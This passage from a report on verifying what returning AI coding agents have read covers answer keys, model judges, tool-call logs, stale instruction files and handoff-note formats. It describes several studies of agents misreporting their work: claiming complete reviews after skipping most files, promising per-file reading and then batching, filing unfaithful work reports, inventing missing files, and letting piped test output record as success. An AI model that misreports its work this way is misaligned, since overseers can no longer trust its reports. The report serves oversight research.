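The key in Liu and colleagues' study also includes undecided matters, which is worth copying. The researchers used the records of a real four-month project to list 17 requirements and six matters that the customer had never settled, such as exactly when to start and stop timing a response. A good agent had to record these six as undecided. If the booking service hasn't decided how long to keep cancelled bookings, the key should contain "undecided" and the owner should fail an agent that confidently answers 30 days. A key with only settled facts would never catch an invented decision, which can do as much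 damage as a forgotten one.

Software can do some of this work. Gorischek's *Knowledge Compressor* describes a prototype from GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, for shortening documentation without losing the information it gives a model. A model first extracts questions and expected answers from the text, and the system discards any questions the model can answer without the text. The system then gives each remaining question and the original text to a model in a fresh context, and drops any question the model can't answer. Finally, an agent shortens the text, rerunning the questions as it goes and restoring material when an answer is wrong. In one run, the prototype cut a 996-token article to 480 tokens using 24 questions.

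The article describes an invented storage system, so that no model could already know the facts. Several questions require reasons as well as facts. In one, the model must say what happens if a machine fails before it has copied a file to two others, and why the designers accept that. The expected answer is that the file is lost and someone has to rebuild it, which is less of a burden than making every upload wait for the copies. Gorischek acknowledges that a model may still guess or use general knowledge, even when told to use only the text.

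The Knowledge Compressor tests documents, but the first half of the process would work well for a status file. If a fresh agent with the whole file in front of it can't say why the team dropped caching, the file doesn't explain the decision clearly enough, and the owner should fix the file before testing a returning agent on it. A person still has to choose among the questions generated this way. The model can only ask about what the text contains, so it won't notice a missing decision or a migration that has already happened, and it may produce as many questions about trivia as about things that could break the service.

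### Grading the answers

Once the owner has an answer key, they can grade replies by exact match, grade them personally, or use a model as judge. Exact match is fast and gives the same result every time. It suits the retry limit if the owner asks for only a number. In a free reply, a search for "7" would wrongly reject "seven" and wrongly accept "we lowered the limit from 7 to 3".

Reasons and plans are much harder to match, as work on pilots' read-backs shows. For *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017) examined 150 exchanges at John F. Kennedy airport in New York because they wanted software to alert controllers to wrong read-backs. They found that acceptable read-backs often differ from the instruction. In one, the pilot reordered the parts and left out a right turn. The controller accepted it, perhaps because the pilot had a map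 and the turn was the obvious way to go. A program that compared the words would have raised an alarm. Likewise, an agent that says "caching is off the table until we can stop two people booking the same slot" has understood the decision, although its answer shares few words with the status file.

A person can catch an error in a read-back, but people miss errors too. Chen and colleagues cite studies from the 1990s in which pilots speaking to airport towers made errors in at most 1 per cent of read-backs, and controllers failed to correct 40 per cent of those errors. A later study of controllers who handle aircraft near airports found errors in 6 per cent of read-backs, and 92 per cent of those errors went uncorrected, though differences in method may explain some of the gap. Controllers miss these errors despite being trained to listen for them. A project owner who has approved twenty correct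 summaries in a row may well skim the next one, and a key helps by giving them particular facts to look for.

A model can grade hundreds of answers cheaply and handle different wording. Factory defends its use of one by citing research in which GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, but that research tested choosing the better of two answers, not deciding whether one answer is correct. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, compare agents' work with the researchers' list of facts, then had people check a sample. The people agreed with 82.4 per cent of its labels on whether the customer had disclosed a fact, but only 70.6 per cent on whether the agent had recorded the fact correctly. The figure of 21 per cent for facts lost between the conversation and the document is therefore rough.

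If a judge agreed with a person on each question 70.6 per cent of the time, independently of the other questions, it would agree on all three of the booking service's facts only about 35 per cent of the time. A stronger model would probably do better, and checking a short answer is easier than searching a long document for a fact. The owner can make the job easier by asking the judge whether the reply gives the retry limit as 7, instead of asking for a score out of 5. But the owner can read three answers in less time than it takes to set up a judge.

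## The case for checking the log of what was read

Everything in a read-back can be accurate even if the agent opened only a few of the project's documents, and a question about the retry limit tests only one line of one file. To find out what the agent read, the owner of the booking service can check the tool-call log. People who favour this approach rely on the harness's record instead of the agent's own account because the agent is what they are testing. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, calls the log a mirror and the agent's statements a portrait.

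The log already exists, so the owner doesn't have to plant strings or write an answer key. The agent doesn't need to know that anyone will check it, so the check gives the agent no reason to read differently from usual. The owner can also use the log to catch shortcuts that a fixed reply would conceal. In one case, an agent said "I reread CLAUDE2.md", but the log showed that it had loaded only a few lines.

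### Computing coverage from a log

Coverage is the share of the required material that reached the agent. Counting the file names in a log would overstate it, since a directory listing can name all 20 documents without returning a line from any of them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, search the log for the text itself:

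1. List the lines of each required file, ignoring blank lines, capital letters, punctuation and extra spaces.
2. Remove every line that also appears in another of the files.
3. Search everything the tools returned to the agent for the lines that are left.

A file counts as touched if a read returned at least one of its remaining lines. The share of remaining lines returned measures how much of the material the agent read.

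The second step matters because files often have lines in common. Several of the booking service's documents may contain the heading "Next steps", so finding those words in a tool's output wouldn't show which document they came from. Finding a line that occurs only in the status file shows that the agent received at least part of that file, whether the agent opened the file, searched it or printed it along with others.

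Smyth and colleagues deliberately set the threshold low, at one line, because an agent may have good reason to search a file instead of reading all of it, and they didn't want to count that as ignoring the file. An untouched file is therefore strong evidence against an agent that claims to have read everything, but a touched file is only weak evidence that the agent read it. Suppose 100 of the status file's 120 lines appear nowhere else, and the agent reads the first 30 lines, which include 20 of those 100. The file counts as touched, but the agent has read only 20 per cent of its unique lines and hasn't seen the retry limit on line 70. An agent could even touch all 20 documents with a single search that returned the title of each.

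The study therefore uses a stricter measure for important facts. The researchers planted defects in the files and, before running any agent, listed every line a reader would need to spot each one. They counted the evidence for a defect as read only if the agent's reads returned all of those lines. The owner of the booking service could do the same for lines 70, 85 and 110 of the status file, which hold the retry limit, the caching decision and the next step.

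### Agents that claimed complete reviews

In September 2026, Smyth and colleagues published OverclaimBench, which uses these measures to test whether agents accurately report how much they have reviewed. It has five tasks: a security audit of a billing service, a review of infrastructure settings, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next few weeks of work. Each task involves 100 to 519 files.

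Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line tools. The other four, open-weight models that anyone can download, ran in Claude Code. The prompts put no pressure on the agents to lie and asked them to say how they had scoped the review. The researchers confirmed that the files for every task would fit in the context of each proprietary model, so a lack of room couldn't explain why those models skipped files.

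In 67.9 per cent of runs, the agent missed at least one required file. A separate model compared the agent's final answer with the list of files the agent had touched. In 52.8 per cent of the incomplete runs, the agent claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not mention the missed files. It admitted missing files in only 19.6 per cent. The table gives rounded percentages, and its last three columns cover only the incomplete runs.

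| Model | Touched every file | Claimed a complete review | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 64 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 59 | 0 | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 74 | 2 | 25 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 10 | 66 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 56 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 34 | 56 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 58 | 37 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 55 | 30 | 15 |
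| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 52 | 13 | 35 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 58 | 8 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 63 | 22 | 15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 74 | 9 | 18 |

Grok-4.6 usually did not report what it had skipped, which would mislead an owner almost as much as a false claim. A check that looked only for false statements would miss these omissions and rank it as the most honest of the twelve models.

In one of the worst cases, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. GPT-5.6-terra's omission was subtler. It wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't put its contents in the agent's context. Claude Opus 5 reported honestly in one run that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named a group of 113 unread proofs as the main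 gap in its review.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. In 17.8 per cent of the runs that accessed every file, the agent still read less than half of the unique lines.

Agents reported a planted defect 83.2 per cent of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8 per cent when they hadn't. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8 per cent, but they had at least told the user that there was more to check.

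This is good evidence for checking a log before an agent resumes work. If the log shows that the agent never received line 70, and the retry limit appears nowhere else, the agent can only guess the limit. The log can't show that the agent will use the limit correctly.

### Reading through subagents

An agent can also pass some of the reading to subagents, other agents it starts to handle parts of a task. In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use subagents in 600 runs and prohibited subagents in another 600.

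| Result | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of unique lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Incomplete runs that claimed a complete review | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Incomplete runs that either claimed a complete review or left the gap unmentioned | 80.7% | 93.8% |

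Subagents clearly helped with the reading, and far fewer runs were incomplete. Misleading reports fell from about 46 to 30 per cent of all 600 runs, although the last row shows that they were more common among the incomplete runs. An owner using subagents therefore has even less reason to trust a report once the log has revealed a gap.

Subagents also make the log harder to interpret. Command-line tools store subagents' activity in different ways, and the researchers had to gather those records separately. An owner who checked only the main agent's log could wrongly conclude that no agent had opened a file. OverclaimBench counts a file as touched if any subagent read it, which makes sense for a joint review but can overstate what the main agent has read. If a subagent reads the booking service's status file and returns a two-line summary, the agent about to edit the code has seen only the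 summary. To check that agent, the owner needs to know what reached its context.

### How far the results carry over

Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to all agent work. They used only five tasks, developed mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. They also made the tasks demanding on purpose, because agents didn't reliably overclaim when the file collections were simpler. Models may behave differently when a task looks like a test, and if they overclaim more when it looks unmonitored, the true rates would be higher.

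The labels also depend on a model's judgment. The researchers had the model judge each incomplete run eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1 per cent of them. This shows that the model is consistent, but not that a person would agree with it.

The agents in OverclaimBench were reviewing files, not returning to a project, and an agent with 20 short documents would probably skip fewer than one with 519. But a returning agent that says "I have read all the project documents" is making the same kind of claim, and its owner has no better reason to believe it without checking the log.

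### Agents told to open each file

OverclaimBench let agents choose how to read. Shin's BS-Bench, released in May 2026, tests whether they follow instructions about how to do a task, such as opening each file individually instead of running one command over all of them. It compares what an agent promises with what its log shows. The six main models date from 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and Mistral Small 24B. Newer models may do better or worse.

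In the main experiment, each agent had 50 files to check and a tool that could process them in one batch. With no extra framing, which Shin summarises as "check these files", the agents promised to follow the procedure at least 90 per cent of the time, but none opened the files individually in any of the 60 sessions.

This result depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the prompt included "do NOT batch read", Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reached 100 per cent compliance, Gemini 93 and Mistral 90, while Llama reached only 10 and GPT-4o stayed at 0. Mentioning a next-day deadline also raised compliance in all six models. The 0 per cent result is therefore better evidence that a model can break its promise than that these models could not follow the procedure.

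Compliance also varied with the type of task:

| Instruction | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Find personal data, mask it, then analyse the file | 4% |
| Read three sources individually, compare them, then give a verdict | 20% |
| Read a file, report the findings, then go on to the next | 63% |
| Record the reason for each decision | 97% |

Shin attributes this to training that rewards agents for explaining themselves but not for taking slow steps that leave no trace in the answer. The pattern fits that explanation, but none of the experiments varied what training rewarded, so they can't confirm it. Whatever the cause, agents were much more likely to read files one at a time when they had to report on each before continuing, so it may help the owner of the booking service to ask a returning agent for one sentence on each document before it opens the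 next.

Taking away the batch tools had a larger effect, raising compliance across three models from 0 to 74.7 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reached 100 per cent, and Llama reached 24. This rise is partly expected, because an agent without a batch tool has few other ways to read the files. But it suggests that an owner who needs each document opened separately should restrict the agent's tools rather than rely on instructions alone. In another experiment, a single correction during the session fixed the problem in all 30 sessions that used the default wording.

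Shin also tested whether people could tell from an agent's text alone if it had followed the procedure. Ten non-expert volunteers judged 29 items, and the main analysis excluded one who had information about the tools. The other nine agreed with one another only slightly more than by chance. The majority of raters didn't correctly identify any of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied. AI judges given the same text were right 40 to 53 per cent of the time on average, and 60 per cent at best. Random guessing among the three labels would be right about 33 per cent of the time. A program that scored the logs was right at least 95 per cent of the time. The human test was small, and Shin acknowledges that experts might do better.

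### What Shin's theorems show

Shin supports these results with two theorems, the first of which is about why the gap between promises and behaviour arises. If training rewards only what a model writes, a model that keeps its promise and one that breaks it can earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour keeping promises. Shin's conclusion that promises will exceed performance on average also assumes that training rewards agreeable promises and that agents then do whatever takes the least effort. The theorem doesn't apply to training that scores what agents do. Efforts to reward honesty directly haven't solved the problem so far, though. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI reduced false claims by its o3 model by rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete runs.

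The second theorem is a direct challenge to questions and read-backs, because it concludes that nobody can detect the gap from text alone. Let *Y* be everything the agent writes, and let *B* be what it does. In the simplest case, *B* is 1 if the agent read the file and 0 if it didn't. Someone who sees only the text can at best estimate the probability that the agent read the file, *p*(*Y*). The difference between what happened and this estimate is

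*D* = *B* − *p*(*Y*).

Under the theorem, no judgment based only on the text, *Y*, contains any information about *D*, the part of the agent's behaviour that the text doesn't predict. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory that processing a message can't add information about its source. A more careful reader or a better AI judge therefore can't learn anything about *D* from the text either.

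The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The judge sees only the text.
- The same text could come from an agent that read the file or from one that didn't.
- *D* is statistically independent of *Y*, meaning that the text reveals nothing about how large *D* is or which way it goes.

The data processing inequality alone shows only that a judgment can't contain more information about *D* than the text does. The last assumption, independence, makes that amount zero.

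This assumption is also much stronger than it looks. When the agent has read the file, *D* is 1 − *p*(*Y*), and when it hasn't, *D* is −*p*(*Y*). If *p*(*Y*) is 0.5 for one reply and 0.9 for another, *D* takes different values for the two replies, so it isn't independent of the text. Unless every reply shows for certain whether the agent has read the file, *D* can be independent only if *p*(*Y*) is the same for all replies. For a yes-or-no question like this one, the theorem therefore assumes that no reply is better evidence of reading than any other.

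That is reasonable for promises, and Shin argues that it holds in the BS-Bench sessions because the agents' shortcuts followed the same pattern whatever they had promised. It is not reasonable for a good probe. Suppose half of all returning agents have read line 70 of the status file, where the owner has put a random string next to the retry limit. Any of them can write "I have read the status file", so that sentence leaves the probability that an agent has read the line at one half. If the probe asks for the string, only an agent that has seen it can give it, so a correct answer raises the probability almost to 1. The agent's answer now depends on whether it read the line. Shin's proof allows for the extreme case, in which the text fully determines the behaviour and a judge can recover the gap from the text alone.

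The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust promises and reports, but not well-made probes. However, a correct answer to a probe doesn't show whether the agent opened the file, found the line with a search or received it from a subagent. An owner who cares about the method, as an auditor might, needs the log.

### False claims in ordinary work

The agents in these two benchmarks worked on tasks that researchers had set. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied what agents tell developers in ordinary work. They sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions, and compared each claim with the record of what the agent had done. In 162 of the reports (37.24 per cent), the record contradicted or didn't support at least one claim.

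Probably only a minority of false claims in ordinary work are about reading. The researchers separately classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them. In 69.3 per cent of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, for example by saying that a fix worked when it didn't. The agent had misreported which actions it took in only 3.8 per cent. The 3.8 per cent figure may be too low, because users notice a broken program more easily than an unopened file.

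False claims about results also matter to a returning agent because they can end up in its notes. In one session, an agent created four new to-do items and reported that the number pending had risen from 6 to 14, when it had risen to 10. The user noticed, and the agent had to correct the total in a file called STATE.md. If nobody had noticed, the next agent could have read the whole file and still got the wrong number, and nothing in the log of its reading would have looked wrong.

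Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which automatically compares a report with the log. It gives GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the report, the record of earlier work and guidance based on the types of false claim the researchers had found. The baseline was the same model with only a simple request to find unfaithful claims.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims it caught | 86.98% | 59.71% |
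| Share of its alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1, which combines both kinds of error across faithful and unfaithful claims | 93.06% | 80.42% |

These scores come from 2,356 claims in 409 reports, after the researchers excluded claims they couldn't settle. They warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, FaithDetector. Some of its false alarms came from requiring too much proof. In one case, an agent said that an installation command had created a file, as that command normally does. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards.

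A tool like this could compare a returning agent's read-back with its log and flag a claim such as "I reviewed all 20 documents" if the log doesn't support it. Nobody seems to have tested it on read-backs, but that claim would be easier to check than many of the claims in the study, because the log shows which documents the agent received.

### What ordinary logs show and miss

An owner checking logs needs some idea of what normal reading looks like. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) report that agents read, searched or wrote documentation in 56.7 per cent of 557 SWE-chat sessions. Instruction files accounted for 35.4 per cent of these interactions, agents' own working notes for 25.1 per cent, and API reference documentation for only 1.3 per cent. Agents therefore most often use the kinds of documents an owner would most want a returning agent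 to read.

Only 15.2 per cent of the interactions came before the agent's first change to a file. Gao and Chen caution that their division of sessions into stages is rough, but agents clearly consult documents throughout their work. An agent that hasn't opened the booking service's deployment guide at the start may open it when it needs to deploy something. An owner who insisted on all 20 documents first would fail that agent for a sensible decision. It makes more sense to require only the few documents that could change the agent's first steps, such as the status file.

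The study also shows that a log can fail to show what an agent has read. When the harness loads an instruction file at launch, the log may contain no tool call for it, so an agent can appear never to have read a file that is entirely in its context. Some agents do most of their file work through typed commands, so the file names appear only in the text of those commands. Until Gao and Chen adjusted their software to search that text, one family of agents seemed never to have used documentation. Searching the log for the lines returned from a file, as OverclaimBench does, avoids the problem with commands but not the one with files loaded at launch. For those, the owner needs the harness's list of loaded files.

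*Friction Note*, a set of notes by Agent Ecosystem Testing, suggests that asking the agent would not reliably fill these gaps in the log. Its tester had agents in Windsurf Cascade read long web pages in chunks and compared their reports with a panel that displayed their activity. GLM-5.1 reported 13 reads when the panel showed 19. SWE-1.6 and Kimi K2.5 each reported reading five positions on a page, but the panel showed them reading up to 12 chunks at a time. Some reports were accurate, including one by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which correctly reported that it had sampled six chunks.

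These agents had read more than they reported, while those in OverclaimBench had often read less than they reported. The tester's examples are few and informal, but they make it less likely that agents misreport their reading only to look thorough. Agents may also be bad at keeping count. Either way, an owner who wants to know how many documents an agent opened should count them in the log.

### Reading without taking in

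A log is evidence only if the agent cannot alter it, so the harness should store it where the agent has no permission to write.

Even a complete and accurate log shows only what reached the agent, not whether the agent used it. Gao and Chen found no sequence in which an agent explicitly checked its code against a document, and agents ran tests less often than usual in the few steps after reading one. The agents may have used what they read in reasoning that the log doesn't capture.

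In OverclaimBench, the agent failed to report a planted defect 16.8 per cent of the time even when it had received every line of the evidence. To investigate this, Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off a single proof that contained a faulty step. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form without mentioning the change. It also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The researchers think the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the written proof, but they haven't established this. Similarly, the log at the booking service could show that line 70 came back with a retry limit of 7, and the agent could still write 3 because most projects use 3.

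## The case for testing the project state and the agent's first actions

The fourth approach tests an agent against the project itself, while canaries, questions and logs test it against its documents. Documents go out of date, so an agent that knows them perfectly can still do the wrong thing. The owner needs an agent that works correctly from the project's current state.

Suppose an agent returns to the booking service and reads all 20 documents to the last line. The owner, who hasn't heard that a colleague has run the table migration, applies every kind of check described so far and adds one of the project itself:

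| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask for a random string beside the migration on line 110 | The agent returns it |
| Ask about the retry limit, the cache and the next step, using the status file as the answer key | 3 out of 3 |
| Search the log for the text of each document | The agent received every line |
| Review the agent's read-back | The owner approves it |
| Ask the database which migrations have run | The table migration has already run |

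The agent has a perfect recall score but is about to repeat a migration. The second run might stop with a harmless error or damage the data, depending on how the developers wrote the migration. Only the last check, a single command, reveals the problem.

### How often documents go stale

In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran an existing documentation checker on 612 instruction files from 356 public repositories. The checker looks for names of functions, files and other code elements that existed when the instruction file was added to the project but have since disappeared. It flagged at least one such name in 23.0 per cent of the repositories.

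That figure is rough. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged names and judged only 32 to be out of date. The checker also missed names that developers added to a file after its first version, and it can't detect a false statement if every name in it is still valid. It would not flag the booking service's next step, because the migration still exists in the code.

Busy, well-maintained projects have the same problem. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes an instruction file for agents at Supabase, a database company, that still listed version 18 of the React library for the company's dashboard for 13 days after the team had moved to version 19. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in OpenAI's Codex repository included an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

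### Notes that a program can check

A programmer once watched an agent review a branch that was 288 commits behind the main version of its project. Developers had already fixed nearly everything it flagged. The programmer, Pandey, in *Handover*, blames an unverified handoff note and proposes a format that software can check. Each note begins with six fields:

| Field | What it records | Possible entry at the booking service |
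|---|---|---|
| `protocol_version` | The version of the Handover format | 1 |
| `handoff` | The name of the piece of work | booking-tables |
| `true_at_sha` | The commit at which the note was true | The last commit of the previous session |
| `first_action` | What the next agent should do first | Run the table migration |
| `verify_cmd` | A command that tests the work | Run the booking tests |
| `status` | How far the work has got | in_progress |

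The commit matters most because a program can use `true_at_sha` to measure how much the project has changed since the note was true. An ordinary summary looks the same on Friday as on Tuesday, even if the team has made forty commits in between. The agent must also supply a verification command before it can set the status to "done", so it can't simply declare success.

Handover's checking program checks a note's form and truth separately. It scores the note's structure from 0 to 100, using only the text. Three optional checks compare the note with the project. One measures the distance from the recorded commit, another runs the verification command, and the third runs a separate test for each claim and lists the claims that fail. The program doesn't use a language model, so confident writing can't influence the result.

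A note can score 100 for form and still be false. The booking service also shows why the owner would need to test individual claims. Running a migration changes the database but not necessarily the code. If the colleague ran one that was already in the repository, there might be no new commits, and the booking tests might still pass. To catch the error, the owner would have to attach a test to the claim, such as a command that lists the migrations that haven't been run on the database.

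Most of the rules in gzkit's *GovZero Session Handoff Schema* concern form. gzkit rejects a note that lacks a required section, contains a placeholder such as "TODO" or cites files that don't exist. For truth, it relies partly on commands that each note must include and partly on the note's age:

| Age of the note | What the returning agent must do |
|---|---|
| Under 24 hours | Resume directly |
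| 24 to 72 hours | Resume with caution and verify key assumptions |
| 72 hours to 7 days | Wait for a person to verify the note |
| Over 7 days | Wait for a person to verify the note, and consider replacing it |

New commits, changed files and a diverging branch can move a note into a stricter category sooner. Age is easy to measure but only loosely related to whether a note is still accurate. The colleague could have run the migration ten minutes after the last session, while the note still counted as fresh. A month-old note may be entirely accurate if nobody has touched the project.

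Verification commands can go stale as well. In July 2026, the developers of pyflow, a tool for analysing Python code, moved some tests to a new folder, but their AGENTS.md file kept the old location. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in pyflow and asked two Claude models to fix them. The agents used the old location in 78 of 80 runs. The test command found no tests and returned an error, but the agents had piped its output through another program to shorten it, so the harness recorded a success. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its fix tested nothing. A checker that ran the command directly would have seen the error. An owner should still check how many tests ran, as well as whether the command succeeded.

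### What inherited notes are worth

If notes are unreliable, an owner might prefer to give a returning agent only the project and let it work out the rest. To measure how much this would hinder the agent, KC and Budathoki's handoff-debt study of June 2026 interrupted an agent at 181 points in 75 tasks. The interrupted agent ran Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. They stopped it after its first edit to the code, after its first test result and, in 31 of the tasks, after its first edit following a failed test.

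At each of these handoff points, successors running three small open-weight models took over under four conditions. They received the repository alone, or the repository plus either the full event record, a free-form summary, or structured notes with fixed fields for items such as changed files, test evidence and remaining uncertainty. An event is an action by the agent or a tool's response to one. Prompt tokens count all the text sent to the model during the run, including text the harness sent repeatedly.

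| Successor | What it received besides the repository | Tasks solved | Median events | Median prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Nothing | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 million |
| Qwen | Full record | 52.5% | 41 | 0.81 million |
| Qwen | Summary | 51.4% | 53 | 0.60 million |
| Qwen | Structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 0.66 million |
| Gemma | Nothing | 42.5% | 49 | 0.74 million |
| Gemma | Full record | 49.2% | 21 | 0.30 million |
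| Gemma | Summary | 44.2% | 33 | 0.32 million |
| Gemma | Structured notes | 43.6% | 39 | 0.32 million |
| Devstral | Nothing | 34.3% | 175 | 3.94 million |
| Devstral | Full record | 49.2% | 73 | 1.66 million |
| Devstral | Summary | 43.6% | 123 | 2.30 million |
| Devstral | Structured notes | 44.8% | 125 | 2.30 million |

The median number of events fell by 20 to 59 per cent and prompt tokens fell by 42 to 63 per cent, while the gains in solved tasks were smaller and less consistent. The full record made the first prompt about twelve times as long as the repository-only prompt, but total token use still fell because the agent explored much less.

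At 61 of the handoff points, the first agent had already solved the task, and the successor only had to avoid breaking the solution. These cases are the study's closest match to the booking service's migration. Devstral left the task unsolved in 23 per cent of them when it had only the repository, but in under 2 per cent when it also had the summary. However, the summaries described the frozen repository accurately, while the booking service's status file would make the agent more likely to repeat finished work.

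Notes could also mislead. On unfinished tasks, Gemma did slightly worse with either kind of notes than with none. KC and Budathoki read individual runs and found successors that trusted the first agent's interpretation and continued down an unproductive path, even though every prompt included an instruction to verify important claims. An owner therefore can't assume that an agent will check its notes just because it was instructed to.

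Inherited knowledge was clearly useful, but the study did not quiz successors before they continued, so nobody knows whether quiz scores would have predicted how well they did.

### Judging an agent by what it produces

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, studied which facts an agent needs when it makes an edit. It can get a fact from its context or from what the model learned in training. They call the number of required facts that neither source supplies the edit's coherence debt:

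*D* = |*C* ∖ (*R* ∪ *K*)|

*C* is the set of facts that the edit requires, *R* is the set of facts in the agent's context, and *K* is the set of facts that the model has from training. *D* is the number of facts in *C* that are in neither *R* nor *K*. Suppose an agent at the booking service writes a module that needs the retry limit, which appears only on line 70. If the agent hasn't seen that line, *D* is 1.

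To test the idea, the researchers built tasks from eight groups of files. Each group depended on one secret number and had four tests. The median run passed all 32 tests when no numbers were missing, and 24, 16, 8 and 0 tests when the researchers removed 2, 4, 6 and 8 numbers, so each missing number led to the failure of the four tests that depended on it. When agents had a fact, it made no detectable difference whether it was next to the instruction that used it or 128,000 characters away.

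Many agents carried on without the facts. With all eight numbers missing, Claude Opus reported that it was blocked in 8 of 8 runs, but Claude Sonnet did so in 2 of 8, Claude Haiku in 1 of 8 and GPT-5 in none. Haiku invented a missing file in three runs. Depending on the model, an agent may therefore never tell its owner that it lacks something.

This behaviour also makes reading a poor measure of preparation. Mohammadi and colleagues scored agents by the share of related files they had read shortly before an edit. The more facts the researchers removed, the more often agents opened the files that should have contained them, apparently looking for what was missing. When the researchers deleted the files, some agents wrote replacements and read those, which earned a perfect score although none of the required facts existed. In 122 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems,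 the score predicted success no better than chance, possibly because the models already knew those popular projects. The researchers conclude that harnesses should check whether an agent has the facts it needs from what it produces rather than what it reads.

This is compatible with OverclaimBench, in which agents rarely reported a defect unless they had read the evidence for it, because the two studies identified the relevant text differently. For OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues listed the exact lines that revealed each defect, while Mohammadi and colleagues mostly had to guess which files mattered from the links between them in the code. In a test where they knew the true dependencies, the links identified only 40 per cent of those dependencies. Counting the files in a log therefore gives weak evidence, but a log is good evidence if the owner knows which lines the agent needs.

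### When the documents and the code disagree

An agent can also have every relevant fact and still choose the wrong source. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a written standard that contradicted the project's working code. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard on every disputed point, even when that meant writing worse code, such as storing money in a form that introduces rounding errors where the existing code used whole cents.

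In 30 further trials, the researchers compared agents given a correct standard, no standard or an outdated standard that specified the worse practice. Agents chose the better practice 100 per cent of the time with the correct standard, 33 per cent with none and 0 per cent with the outdated one. The outdated standard was worse than none because it stopped agents from learning from the code.

Xu and Wu found that an agent can notice that its instruction file conflicts with the code and still follow the file. They built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the code used another. Agents followed the outdated file in 90.1 per cent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and still mostly followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only 2 of 80. In 20 runs, Codex changed existing code so that it followed the outdated file, and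 in 17 of those runs the code no longer passed the tests that came with the project. So an agent could correctly identify an outdated rule in a read-back and then obey it.

Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 per cent. This is a large improvement from one sentence, but in every project the file was the outdated source. If the booking service's team had just decided to raise the retry limit from 3 to 7 and hadn't yet changed the code, the same sentence would make an agent more likely to keep the limit at 3.

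Stale documents don't always do serious harm. Mehtiyev and colleagues studied outdated instructions from three real projects in 732 runs, and agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whether the instruction was stale, corrected or missing. The clearest effect was about two extra tool calls per run for Sonnet in pyflow. An agent sent to a missing folder soon has to look elsewhere, but if it follows an outdated convention, its code works and it sees no error. None of the agents corrected an instruction file, so later agents would find the same outdated instructions. Only 21 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path ended with a report that mentioned the mismatch.

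### Trap tasks

If agents can describe a rule correctly and still act against it, the most direct check is to give them a task. A trap task is a small first assignment that goes wrong if the agent ignores a recorded decision. For example, the owner of the booking service could ask for a faster calendar. Caching is an obvious solution, so an agent that has missed or forgotten the double bookings may well propose it. The request shouldn't mention the earlier decision, and the agent should work in a copy of the project.

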